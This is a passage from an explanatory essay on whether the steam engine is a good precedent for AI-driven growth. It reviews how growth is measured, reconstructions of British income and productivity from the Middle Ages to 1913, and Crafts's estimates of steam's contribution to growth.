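# The steam engine as a precedent for economic growth from AI

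## What the comparison claims and how growth is measured

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up economic growth often compare it with the steam engine. Steam power was the major new technology of the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Before then, income per person in Britain had barely grown from year to year. By 1850 it was growing at about one per cent a year. The argument is usually that steam transformed growth and AI is the same kind of technology, so AI may do as much for growth, or more.

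In popular versions of the comparison, AI could do for cognitive work what engines and machinery did for physical work. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025), for example, suggests that AI could do much of this work and help with most of the rest. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, repeat the phrase "steam engine of the mind" but think written language is the better parallel, since AI works on symbols and knowledge. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure growth.

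### Who makes the comparison

In *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 report chapter, the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence". The first was the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The council mostly considers AI that can do only some human tasks, though it accepts that AI able to do all of them would lead to "absolutely explosive growth".

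In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the economics writer Niall Kishtainy (2025) thinks AI probably belongs with steam, electricity and computing. But the history makes him cautious, because steam's gains came only after 1830. The industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. He expects AI to bring gains sooner than steam did, though perhaps not the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict.

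Other economists have gone further. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement signed by sixteen Nobel laureates, warns of a transformation that could be larger and far quicker than the Industrial Revolution, but it gives no growth figure. Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, said that "steam, electricity, and computers each gave societies decades to adapt" and that AI may give them a few years. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

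Company leaders give numbers more readily. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told an audience in 2025 that he would accept that artificial general intelligence had arrived when the developed world was growing at 10 per cent, a rate he said "may have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution" (GeekWire, 2025).

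Sam Altman of OpenAI told developers in September 2026 that he found talk of a new Industrial Revolution rather unpleasant and would prefer a new Renaissance, according to CNN Chile's *CEO de OpenAI defiende que la IA impulsará un nuevo Renacimiento* (2026). He objected to turning people into cogs in a machine, which does not affect the argument about growth. Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, replied that the Renaissance is a model of elite patronage and that the industrial precedent is the one that promises widespread prosperity.

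Nadella's 10 per cent is about ten times the British figure for 1850. It is unclear what Hassabis would count as ten Industrial Revolutions. Much of the disagreement about the precedent comes from people using different measures.

### The measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and economists adjust it for inflation before comparing years. GDP per capita, or output per person, is GDP divided by the population. The two can grow at very different rates, because a country with more people will usually produce more even if nobody is better off. Growth in total output approximately equals growth in output per person plus population growth. If total output rises 3 per cent and population rises 1 per cent, output per person rises about 2 per cent.

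Population growth could explain only a small part of Nadella's figure. For total output to grow at 10 per cent a year while output per person grew at 1 per cent, Britain's population would have had to double every eight years.

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It usually moves with GDP per capita, but one can rise without the other. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, then a machine allows 90 of them to produce the same amount and the other ten lose their jobs. Labour productivity rises by 11 per cent, but GDP per capita stays the same. When people work longer hours, GDP per capita rises, but output per hour may not.

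Output per worker can itself rise for two reasons. Workers may have more equipment, which economists call capital deepening, or the economy may get more out of the same workers and equipment. The second is total factor productivity, or TFP. Growth accounting is the method that separates them, and in its simplest form it is one line:

growth in output per worker = α × growth in capital per worker + growth in TFP

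Here α is capital's share of national income, often about a third. If capital per worker grows at 3 per cent a year, capital deepening contributes 1 percentage point. If output per worker grew at 2 per cent, the remaining point is TFP. (Studies of early Britain usually add land as a further input.)

The White House economists describe TFP as a measure of efficiency and technological progress, and say that growth in rich countries comes mainly from it. It is closer than GDP to what the steam argument is about. But economists calculate TFP as the growth left over after subtracting the contribution of inputs, so any error in measuring those inputs ends up in it too. A new technology can also raise growth without raising TFP. A steam engine is capital, so a mill owner who buys one adds to capital deepening, and TFP includes only the gain beyond that. Spending on data centres likewise counts towards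 GDP straight away, before anyone has used them to produce anything more cheaply.

### Percentage points, ratios and compounding

If growth in income per person rises from 0.1 per cent a year to 1 per cent, it has risen by 0.9 percentage points, or tenfold. These two measures give different results when applied to a modern economy growing at 2 per cent. Adding 0.9 points gives growth of 2.9 per cent, which doubles income in 24 years, while multiplying by ten gives 20 per cent, which doubles it in less than four.

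Small differences in the rate matter this much because growth compounds, with each year's increase building on those of earlier years. At an annual growth rate g, written as a decimal, the doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g). For low rates, it is approximately 70 divided by the percentage rate.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
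| 0.1% | 693 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 70 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.22 | 2.69 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.63 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.59 | 117 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | about 498,000 |

The last row is roughly what economists call explosive growth, about ten times the current growth rate of world output. The second row is the rate Britain had reached by 1850. Britain's rise to that rate, about one percentage point, is the historical benchmark here.

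One reason to be wary of the ratio is that a tiny revision changes it a lot when the starting rate is close to zero. If growth before industrialisation was 0.05 per cent and not 0.1, the rise to 1 per cent is twentyfold instead of tenfold, while the rise in percentage points only goes from 0.9 to 0.95. If earlier growth was exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. Still, people who study very long stretches of history tend to think in ratios, because each great economic era seems to have grown at a multiple of the rate of the previous one. Freethink's suggestion that another such era would bring sustained double-digit growth is based on this pattern.

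Hassabis's phrase is compatible with growth of 12 per cent a year or about 34 per cent, depending on how it is read. Ten times the benchmark would add ten points to annual growth, bringing it to 12 per cent. But he also said ten times the speed. A century of growth at 1 per cent a year multiplies income by 2.7, a gain of 170 per cent. Ten times that gain in a tenth of the time would multiply income by 18 within a decade, or about 34 per cent a year.

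### What "the same kind of technology" means

The second step of the argument classes steam and AI as what economists call general-purpose technologies. These have much room for improvement, come to be used widely and in many ways, and prompt further inventions. The term comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, quotes their 1995 definition of such technologies as having "potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors" and "technological dynamism".

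A feedback loop sets the class apart from other useful inventions. An invention in one industry makes research more productive in the industries that use it. Their new products and methods give the original industry reason to improve the invention, and the better version opens up more uses. Engineers kept making steam engines more efficient, for example, while others worked out how to drive ships with them. Agrawal and colleagues stress that the follow-on inventions cost money and take years, and that many of them are changes in how firms organise work.

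Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar gave a stricter definition of a general-purpose technology in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. It must be a single technology, recognisable as the same thing throughout its life, that starts with much scope for improvement and eventually has wide use, many different uses and many spillovers. A spillover is a productivity gain outside the activity that pays for the technology. This definition is hard to apply early because most of the criteria are met only later. An observer in 1780 could have seen that steam engines had room for improvement, but very little of their later spread, variety of uses or spillovers.

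Agrawal and colleagues proceed as if AI is a general-purpose technology, but they call the question open because AI might be a late extension of information technology, or not a general-purpose technology at all. Their examples are search engines, news feeds and fraud detection, so their doubt predates systems that write software and prove theorems. It looks weaker now. Kishtainy thinks AI is likely to qualify.

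But membership in this class isn't enough to prove the argument. The same economists also give interchangeable parts, railways, the internal combustion engine and the internet as examples. Because the class includes technologies as different as the steam engine and the internet, we can infer only that the gains will probably spread across industries and arrive late, not how big they will be or whether growth will stay higher once they have arrived.

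### A growth break and a level effect

A level effect is a one-time rise in output. Growth speeds up during the rise and then returns to its old rate. A growth break is a lasting change in the trend growth rate.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and grows at 2 per cent a year. In one case, a new technology raises output by 10 per cent, spread evenly over ten years, and then produces no further gains. In the other, it permanently raises growth to 3 per cent.

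| Output, starting from 100 | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 122 | 269 | 724 |
| Level effect of 10% | 134 | 296 | 797 |
| Growth break of 1 point | 134 | 438 | 1,922 |

The two cases are practically identical for the first decade. Growth is 3 per cent in both, so output data from those years alone cannot show which one has happened. The Industrial Revolution is a striking precedent because growth stayed higher, and a few years of strong growth from AI would not by themselves show that it was being repeated.

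Published estimates for AI mostly concern the level of GDP, not its yearly growth rate. The table in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), an earlier version of the White House chapter, lists gains from about 1 per cent to 45 per cent of GDP, in most rows over eight to ten years. The final row also gives 45 per cent, but as a yearly growth rate, for an economy where AI can do every human task. A 45 per cent gain spread over ten years adds a little under 4 percentage points a year to growth, while growth of 45 per cent a year for ten years multiplies output by 41.

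One new machine, however good, would ordinarily have only a level effect, meaning that it raises output but stops adding to growth once every mill has an engine. Lasting growth requires continued improvements. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts sees the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run but did little for productivity at first. He thinks AI might do something similar if it makes research more productive. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, machines that could carry out all of production, including making more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically even without automated research.

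### What the argument depends on

Judging the comparison requires knowing how much British economic growth accelerated, what caused the acceleration, and how much of that cause AI shares. The size of the acceleration can be estimated from historical records. Its cause is more contested, and the answer affects which parts of the British experience might apply to AI.

Carlota Perez (2024), an economist who studies technological revolutions, argues that a long upsurge in development requires a group of connected innovations and new infrastructure, such as steam together with the railways, and that no single technology can drive one. If she is right, it would be better to compare steam and the railways with AI and whatever power supplies, robots and new kinds of firm develop around it than to compare the steam engine with AI alone.

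The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* gives steam a more decisive role. On its account, towns and small-scale industry grew from 1600 to 1800 but were held back by a shortage of land. Land was a bottleneck, an input that the economy could neither expand easily nor replace. Around 1800 steam made it possible to replace land, and growth accelerated. The essay warns that the parallel with AI, in which labour is today's bottleneck and AI replaces it, is not so simple. The parallel would fail altogether if another input turned out to be nearly as scarce once AI had replaced labour.

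## Historical records of income and productivity in Britain

The British government first published an estimate of national income in 1941. Historians have reconstructed the figures for earlier centuries from documents kept for other reasons, such as manor accounts, tithe records and customs records. Every growth rate quoted for the Industrial Revolution comes from such a reconstruction. Since the 1960s historians have revised these figures heavily, mostly to show that growth began earlier and was slower.

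### Rebuilding GDP without national accounts

Most people now take Britain's historical GDP figures from *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, a 2015 book by Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors. They estimated the output of farming, industry and services separately. For farming, they combined estimates of the farmed area with crop yields and animal numbers from manor accounts and, for later years, probate inventories. For industry, they tracked well-documented goods such as tin, iron and woollen cloth. Services left few records, so the team inferred much of that sector's output from other evidence, such as the growth of towns. They then added up the three sectors and divided by estimated population to get GDP per capita for each year from 1270 to 1870.

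A second method adds up wages, rents and profits, which should equal the value of everything the economy produces. Using this method, the economic historian Gregory Clark found in 2010 that English incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) reports output-based estimates in which GDP per person doubled between the early fourteenth century and 1700, from £6.07 to £12.68 at 1700 prices. The two sets of estimates differ greatly on how rich England was but much less on how fast it grew, because a doubling over four centuries is growth of less than 0.2 per cent a year.

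The Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison, gathers reconstructions like these for many countries so that people can compare them. For some places it has a few figures going back to the year 1. Econlib, an economics website, describes the result as a visually flat line until the seventeenth century. Some of that flatness is assumed, because where Maddison had little evidence about an ancient economy, he often put its income per person at or just above 400 dollars a year in 1990 prices, his figure for bare subsistence.

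Even with a good yearly series, the trend is hard to see because harvests, wars and disease moved income sharply from year to year. Crafts and Mills first fitted a smooth curve to the output-side figures. The standard error on trend growth, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, was about 0.8 percentage points. That is almost as large as the historical benchmark, and trend growth did not differ significantly between any two periods. They then assumed that trend growth was constant except for changes at a few dates, which gave much more precise estimates.

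| Period | Trend growth of GDP per person, per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% |

These intervals are narrower than the evidence justifies. Crafts and Mills chose the dates when the trend bends by eye, starting from Broadberry's account, and treated his figures as reliable. The intervals therefore reflect how far income strayed from its trend, but not gaps in the manor accounts or errors in the estimated medieval population.

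### The rise to one per cent

According to the economist Matt Clancy, in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026), GDP per capita grew at about 0.07 per cent a year from 1252 to 1652. Growth then rose slowly to about 1.02 per cent a year by 1850 and stayed there until 1913. Income rises by about a third in 400 years at the earlier rate and almost doubles in 63 years at the later one.

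Even the rise of a third may have had little to do with steady progress. The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population, leaving the survivors with more land and equipment each. Crafts and Mills estimate that GDP per person jumped by 36 per cent and stayed at the higher level. A jump that large could account for all the growth in Clancy's first four centuries. Crafts and Mills find trend growth of only 0.03 per cent a year both before and after the plague.

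The slow rise in the middle period was uneven. In the Crafts and Mills estimates, growth from 1663 to 1707 was nearly as fast as in Victorian times, then fell by two-thirds and stayed low for more than a century. Economics Observatory, a website where British economists explain research, describes trend growth above 0.25 per cent a year as "rare or impossible" before industrialisation. If the output-side figures are right, trend growth exceeded that rate in the late seventeenth century.

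Income per person almost doubled over the two middle periods, from 1663 to 1822, before the final acceleration. Steam cannot have caused the first part of this growth, because Thomas Newcomen did not build his first working engine until 1712.

### The subsistence floor

People cannot live below some minimum income, which the development economist Lant Pritchett put in 1997 at about 250 dollars a year in 1985 prices. If you start from a known income and run growth backwards at any substantial rate, you soon fall below that minimum, so actual growth must have been slower. Pritchett used this argument mainly to work out how poor today's poor countries could have been in 1870, but it also applies to England, and it hardly depends on medieval records.

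English income must have grown by less than 0.5 per cent a year on average over the 400 years before 1700. To reach £12.68 by 1700 at that rate, it would have had to start at £1.72, less than a third of the £6.07 estimated for the early fourteenth century. At 1 per cent a year, it would have had to start at about £0.24, a twenty-fifth of the estimate. England suffered severe famines in the early fourteenth century, so people could not have lived on so much less than they had.

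If income at the end of a period of T years is R times the subsistence floor, average annual growth cannot have been more than about ln R ÷ T. An economy at four times subsistence could have averaged at most 0.35 per cent a year over the previous 400 years, or 0.14 per cent over the previous thousand. This limit approaches zero as the period gets longer, regardless of the quality of the records.

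But this limits only the average growth rate. An economy could have grown at 1 per cent a year for fifty years and then lost the gain, or stayed at twice subsistence for centuries. The floor also doesn't show when the break occurred, since a country with any income above subsistence can begin to grow at any time.

In 1798, Thomas Malthus offered an explanation for why incomes stayed low. As the economist Basil Halperin summarises it in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, when wages rose, more babies survived and the population grew until wages fell back to subsistence. On this account, better technology before industrialisation increased the population but hardly raised income per person. Historical wage data show that this effect was rather weak in England.

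### A slower Industrial Revolution

For a long time, the standard growth figures for the Industrial Revolution were much higher. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that output per worker grew at 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, and Charles Feinstein's 1981 growth accounts showed TFP surging in the same decades. It looked as if the famous inventions of the 1760s and 1770s had transformed the economy within a generation or two.

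In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley argued that growth had been much slower than earlier estimates implied. Much of the difference came from giving less weight to cotton, which grew far faster than most other industries. If cotton output grows at 8 per cent a year and the rest of industry at 1 per cent, total industrial output grows at 2.4 per cent when cotton makes up a fifth of industry, but at 1.7 per cent when it makes up a tenth. Historians who relied too heavily on fast-growing, well-documented industries would therefore overestimate overall growth.

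Most economic historians came to accept the revision. Mokyr, in *Editor's Introduction*, described a growing consensus that early industrial growth had been slower than once thought, "though not universally shared". Some historians even wanted to drop the term Industrial Revolution. Broadberry's figures later gave the revision more support. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used them to redo the growth accounts and judged Deane and Cole's estimate of 1.3 per cent much too high, since the new data give about 0.3 per cent.

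| Per cent a year | 1770–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total output | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Contribution of labour | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Contribution of capital | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Contribution of land | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| TFP growth | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| TFP growth, from incomes | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Growth in output per worker | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

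Crafts included land as a third input, and the first TFP row is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of all three inputs. As a check, he also calculated TFP by adding up the growth of real wages, profit rates and rents, weighted by their shares of national income. If all three rise, the economy must be producing more per unit of labour, capital and land.

The two methods should give the same result but differ by up to 0.2 percentage points, so at least some of the data are wrong. Both show growth rising gradually to between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent a year after 1830, with no surge at the start of the century. Crafts thinks the rise was gradual partly because the new technology reached so little of the economy. In 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4 per cent of workers.

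The lower growth estimates also imply that Britain had already grown somewhat before 1760. Historians know British income in the mid-nineteenth century fairly well. If it grew more slowly up to that point than Deane and Cole thought, it must have been higher in 1760. Historians therefore moved much of the growth they had subtracted from the Industrial Revolution to earlier periods.

Total output did grow much faster. Britain's real GDP grew at 2.3 per cent a year in its strongest period, about the same as the American rate since 2000 (Rinehart 2026, *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*). But population growth also rose, from about 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 per cent over the next fifty years. Crafts calculates that in earlier times such an increase would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent, but instead they rose by 12 per cent. This was a considerable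 achievement that figures for income per person largely don't show.

### The later step to two per cent

Growth later accelerated beyond 1 per cent a year. GDP per person in the United States has grown at a steady 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years, as Halperin describes, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the same figure.

The step from 1 to 2 per cent partly reflects a switch from Britain to America. Britain grew at about 1 per cent until 1913. America was poorer than Britain in the 1870s and overtook it around 1900, so some of its growth in those decades was catch-up growth, which comes from adopting technology already in use elsewhere. Since about 1900 it has been a frontier economy, one that already uses the best technology available and has to grow mainly by inventing more. Its twentieth-century growth rate of 2 per cent therefore best describes growth at the frontier.

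This second step may have been the larger one. In his economic history class notes, *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* (2026), Brad DeLong puts technological progress at 20 per cent a century from 1600 to 1775 (about 0.2 per cent a year), 80 per cent a century from 1775 to 1875 (about 0.6 per cent a year), and 2 per cent a year since then. These are rough figures for the world's technology and don't measure British income. Still, treating the historical benchmark of one percentage point as the full effect of industrialisation leaves out whatever happened after 1870.

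### Measuring productivity through the plague

Historians have better records of wages and population than of almost anything else in the medieval economy. But wages alone are not a reliable measure of technological progress, as *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) explains. From 1300 to 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and real wages rose steeply. From 1450 to 1600, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Someone who judged technology by wages alone would conclude that it had improved and then declined, when it may hardly have changed.

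Their solution is to estimate a labour demand curve, which gives the wage that employers will pay for each size of workforce. In the simplest version, farmers produce output Y from land Z and labour L:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

A is productivity, and α measures how important land is. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker has less of it to work with and adds less to output. If employers pay workers what the last one adds, the wage W is

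W = (1 − α) × A × (Z ÷ L)^α

Wages therefore rise when productivity rises or when the population falls. In logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, the change in productivity comes to

change in log A = change in log W + α × change in log L

If α is 0.7 and plague halves the population, wages would be expected to rise by about 62 per cent without any change in productivity, so the formula gives zero productivity growth for a rise of that size. If the population instead grows by 10 per cent and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 7 per cent, because otherwise wages would have fallen.

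The results depend heavily on α, which can be estimated from the Black Death. The plague killed people for reasons unrelated to English technology, so the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s should mostly come from the fall in population. Bouscasse and colleagues skip the 1350s because Parliament passed a law in 1351 that capped wages at their pre-plague level, though by the 1360s employers were paying much more anyway. The comparison gives an α of 0.70.

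The wage figures are for unskilled building workers and come from records that Clark collected. The population figures come from a well-established series from 1540 onwards, and before that from manor records and payments that villagers made as a kind of head tax. All the figures are ten-year averages, from the 1250s to the 1860s.

They also allowed productivity growth to change twice, and fixed the second break at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution. They estimated the date of the first break, allowing it to fall anywhere between 1550 and 1800, and found that 1600 was most likely. This estimate is imprecise, since in the simplest version of the model there is only a 59 per cent chance that the break came before 1640. Because they chose 1810 in advance, their results are evidence of how much growth changed around then, but not that it changed in 1810 rather than, say, 1780 or 1830.

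Bouscasse and colleagues ran three main versions of the model. The second adds capital, such as buildings and tools. The third, which they prefer, also allows land to become less important after 1760.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% a decade | 4% a decade (0.4% a year) | 19% a decade (1.8% a year) |
| Capital added | 0% a decade | 3% a decade (0.3% a year) | 16% a decade (1.5% a year) |
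| Land's importance allowed to fall | 0% a decade | 2% a decade (0.2% a year) | 5% a decade (0.5% a year) |

Estimated productivity growth before 1600 is zero in every version of the model. The later estimates fall as the model becomes more detailed, because productivity growth is what remains after other sources of growth are accounted for. Once capital is included, some of the growth previously counted as productivity is attributed to having more tools and buildings. In the preferred version, the uncertainty ranges are 1 to 4 per cent a decade for the middle period and 3 to 8 per cent for the last.

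The growth estimates could be wrong if medieval employers did not pay competitive wages, and many workers were serfs who could not freely leave their lord's land. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that the estimates would be unaffected if employers always underpaid by the same proportion. If workers gradually became freer and their pay moved closer to what they produced, the model would wrongly count this as productivity growth, but they expect the error to be small because the change was slow. They chose building workers partly because more of them worked voluntarily.

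Another problem is that people may have worked more days a year in some centuries than in others. Historians disagree about how much the working year changed. In one recent set of estimates, it grew a lot longer after 1600. Using those estimates raises productivity growth slightly, to 3 per cent a decade before 1800 and 6 per cent afterwards, but doesn't change the start date.

In the same model, Malthus's mechanism was weak. A doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population would have taken more than a century to recover half of its losses, and about 350 years in the preferred version of the model. English wages could therefore stay well above subsistence for many generations. Growth was slow before 1600 because productivity was not growing, rather than because rapid population growth cancelled out productivity gains.

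Their estimates put English productivity 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500, whereas Clark's earlier series shows it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Part of the gap comes from an error in the 2010 version of Clark's series, which created a false drop of over a fifth between 1540 and 1550. The rest comes from differences in data and method. Robert Allen's separate estimates for farming alone show an even larger rise, of 162 per cent, so Clark's flat series looks less likely than theirs.

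### The falling importance of land

Changing how land is treated affects the nineteenth-century figure most. Before industrialisation, land limited the supply of energy in particular, because fields fed the workers and horses, and forests supplied firewood.

Coal removed the limit that land had placed on energy use. England and Wales used almost eleven times as much energy in 1850 as in 1700, according to the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce. Coal use rose twentyfold, while energy from all other sources less than doubled. Bouscasse and colleagues regard the steam engine as the main cause, since it turned coal into motion and so let coal replace muscles as well as firewood. But the move away from land began before steam. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, when people burned it for heat and nobody had a working steam engine.

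To estimate how far land's importance fell, they look at rents. After 1760 the number of workers and the amount of capital grew enormously, while the amount of land stayed the same. If land had been as necessary as before, landowners could have charged far more for it. Rents rose only modestly, so land must have mattered less. In the model, α falls from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 by 1860. (The 0.54 is consistent with the earlier 0.70, which is the slope of the labour demand curve after allowing for capital.)

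An α of 0.54 means that increasing both labour and capital by 1 per cent raises output by only 0.46 per cent, because the land doesn't grow with them. With an α of 0.29, output rises by 0.71 per cent. On Crafts's figures, Britain's workforce grew by 1.3 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, and its capital by 2.9 per cent. This growth would add about 1 per cent a year to output with the old weights for labour and capital, and about 1.5 per cent with the weights for 1860. The extra half a percentage point is as large as the total productivity growth in the preferred estimate for the period.

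This is why the estimate of productivity growth in the nineteenth century drops from 16 per cent a decade to 5. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If land had kept its old importance, this growth alone would have cut wages by more than half. Wages actually rose, and a model that holds the importance of land (α) constant can explain that only with a huge rise in productivity. If land became less important over time, population growth lowered wages less, and a smaller rise in productivity is enough to explain the increase in wages.

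Bouscasse and colleagues admit that the difference is partly one of labels. Replacing horses and firewood with coal was itself a new technology, and a simpler model would count it as productivity. Total output is the same either way. Their 5 per cent figure therefore does not measure everything that new technology did for Britain, and comparing it with a modern TFP figure would be a mistake without explaining how the model treats land.

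The exact size of the land effect is also open to doubt. Crafts puts rent at 21.8 per cent of national income in 1770, falling to 8.5 per cent by 1860. Bouscasse and colleagues also find a decline, but from a much higher starting share of 0.54. The two starting figures can differ if workers were a poor substitute for land, as they probably were. Bouscasse and colleagues adjust for this in their simplest model, and land's share is still 0.46. If land was less important to begin with, Britain had less to gain from reducing its dependence on it. However, the finding of modest productivity growth does not depend on a very large land effect, because Crafts's own accounts give land a small weight throughout and still show TFP growing at only 0.6 to 0.8 per cent a year after 1830.

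### How large, how early and how sudden the break was

The growth rate of GDP per person rose by about one percentage point compared with the Middle Ages, and by less compared with the eighteenth century. The ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one depends even more on the starting point.

| Comparison | Before | After | Rise in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy, 1252–1652 and 1850–1913 | 0.07% | 1.02% | 0.95 | 15 |
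| Crafts and Mills, 1270–1663 and 1822–1913 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 1.00 | 34 |
| Crafts and Mills, 1707–1822 and 1822–1913 | 0.27% | 1.03% | 0.76 | 4 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, TFP, 1600–1800 and 1810–1860 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3 | 2.5 |

The first two rows cover the whole transition from a medieval economy to an industrial one, which took about two centuries. The third is closer to what people usually mean when they say the Industrial Revolution changed growth. A fourfold rise from a very low rate is a much less dramatic precedent than a fifteenfold one, although it still includes most of the increase in percentage points.

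The date at which British growth accelerated depends on the measure. Crafts and Mills place the break for total GDP in 1781, when trend growth rose from 0.6 to 2.0 per cent a year. Growth in industrial output rose at the same time, from 0.7 to 2.7 per cent. Growth in GDP per person did not accelerate until 1822, because most of the extra output before then went to supporting a larger population. Productivity began to grow steadily much earlier, with the best estimate being around 1600.

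Economic historians disagree about how sudden the Industrial Revolution was. According to Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, measured efficiency growth in successful economies rose from close to zero to close to 1 per cent a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800 in England. He considers the event hard to explain because the change was so sudden. By contrast, Broadberry and Zhai (2026), in *Innovation and the great divergence*, trace the upward trend in north-west Europe's income after 1700 to a process that began in the fourteenth century and was driven by innovation.

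Slow growth seems most likely to have begun in the 1600s, with a larger acceleration in the 1820s and 1830s. The output-side figures and the new productivity estimates both have almost no trend growth before the seventeenth century, so they don't support a smooth rise from the fourteenth. They also fit poorly with growth starting from zero in 1800. The acceleration was quick by historical standards, but it came late. In 1820, half a century after James Watt patented his improved steam engine, output per worker was only 16 per cent higher than in 1770, and it had fallen slightly since 1810.

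## How much of Britain's growth came from steam

Output per worker grew little in the half-century after Watt's patent, partly because Britain still had very few steam engines. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimated that before 1830 steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Steam's contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a hundred years after the patent, when it made up about a third of the growth in output per worker.

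### The social saving from steam

Economic historians first measured the importance of steam by its social saving, meaning the resources an economy saves by producing the same output with a new technology and not the old one. The American economist Robert Fogel made the method famous in 1964, when he applied it to railways. If canals would have charged p_W to carry a ton of freight, railways charged p_R, and railways carried q tons, then

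social saving = (p_W − p_R) × q

The result is usually too high, because people would have sent less freight at canal prices and so paid the extra cost on fewer tons. Even so, Fogel found that railway freight saved the United States no more than 4.7 per cent of its national product in 1890, according to a review by Crafts (2003), *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras*. Fogel concluded that no single innovation had been vital to nineteenth-century growth.

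In 1978 G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated how much poorer Britain would have been in 1800 if Watt had never improved the steam engine. He put the loss at about 0.1 per cent of national income, or four months of growth at 0.3 per cent a year. The loss was small because few businesses yet used Watt's engine, and Britain would still have had water wheels and Newcomen's older engines.

G. R. Hawke found a larger saving for railways: £9.7 million for England and Wales in 1850, when British GDP was £523 million. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, argued that, given these modest savings, historians should not have been surprised by the later finding that productivity grew slowly.

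### Crafts's growth accounts

A social saving concerns the level of income in a single year. To measure steam's contribution to growth over time, Crafts adapted an equation that Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had used to study computers:

growth in output per worker = s_O × growth in other capital per worker + s_S × growth in steam capital per worker + γ × TFP growth in steam + φ × TFP growth in the rest of the economy

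Here s_S is the share of national income that steam capital earns, and s_O is the share that all other capital earns. The weights γ and φ are the gross output of the steam sector and of the rest of the economy, each divided by GDP. (They add up to more than 1 because gross output includes goods that one business sells to another.)

Steam's contribution to growth is the gain from having more steam power per worker (capital deepening) plus the gain from supplying that power more cheaply (TFP growth in steam).

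Crafts measures capital deepening by the growth of steam horsepower per worker, which was 3.9 per cent a year between 1870 and 1910. Income from steam engines was 2.2 per cent of national income, so capital deepening added 3.9 × 0.022, or about 0.09 percentage points a year, to growth in output per worker.

He estimates TFP from the cost of steam power to the mill owner. If the prices of coal, labour and machinery stay the same while the cost of a horsepower falls by 2 per cent, the owner must be getting about 2 per cent more power from the same inputs. Multiplying the fall in cost by the amount of power in use gives the social saving of newer engines over older ones.

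Crafts works through the calculation for 1870 to 1910. At 1900 prices, one horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, including fuel, labour, interest and depreciation. That is a fall of 1.7 per cent a year. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower by the end of the period, so the total saving was

£3.9 × 9.659 million = £37.67 million

This came to 1.84 per cent of GDP, which added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth over forty years. Capital deepening added another 0.09 points a year, so stationary engines contributed 0.14 points a year in total.

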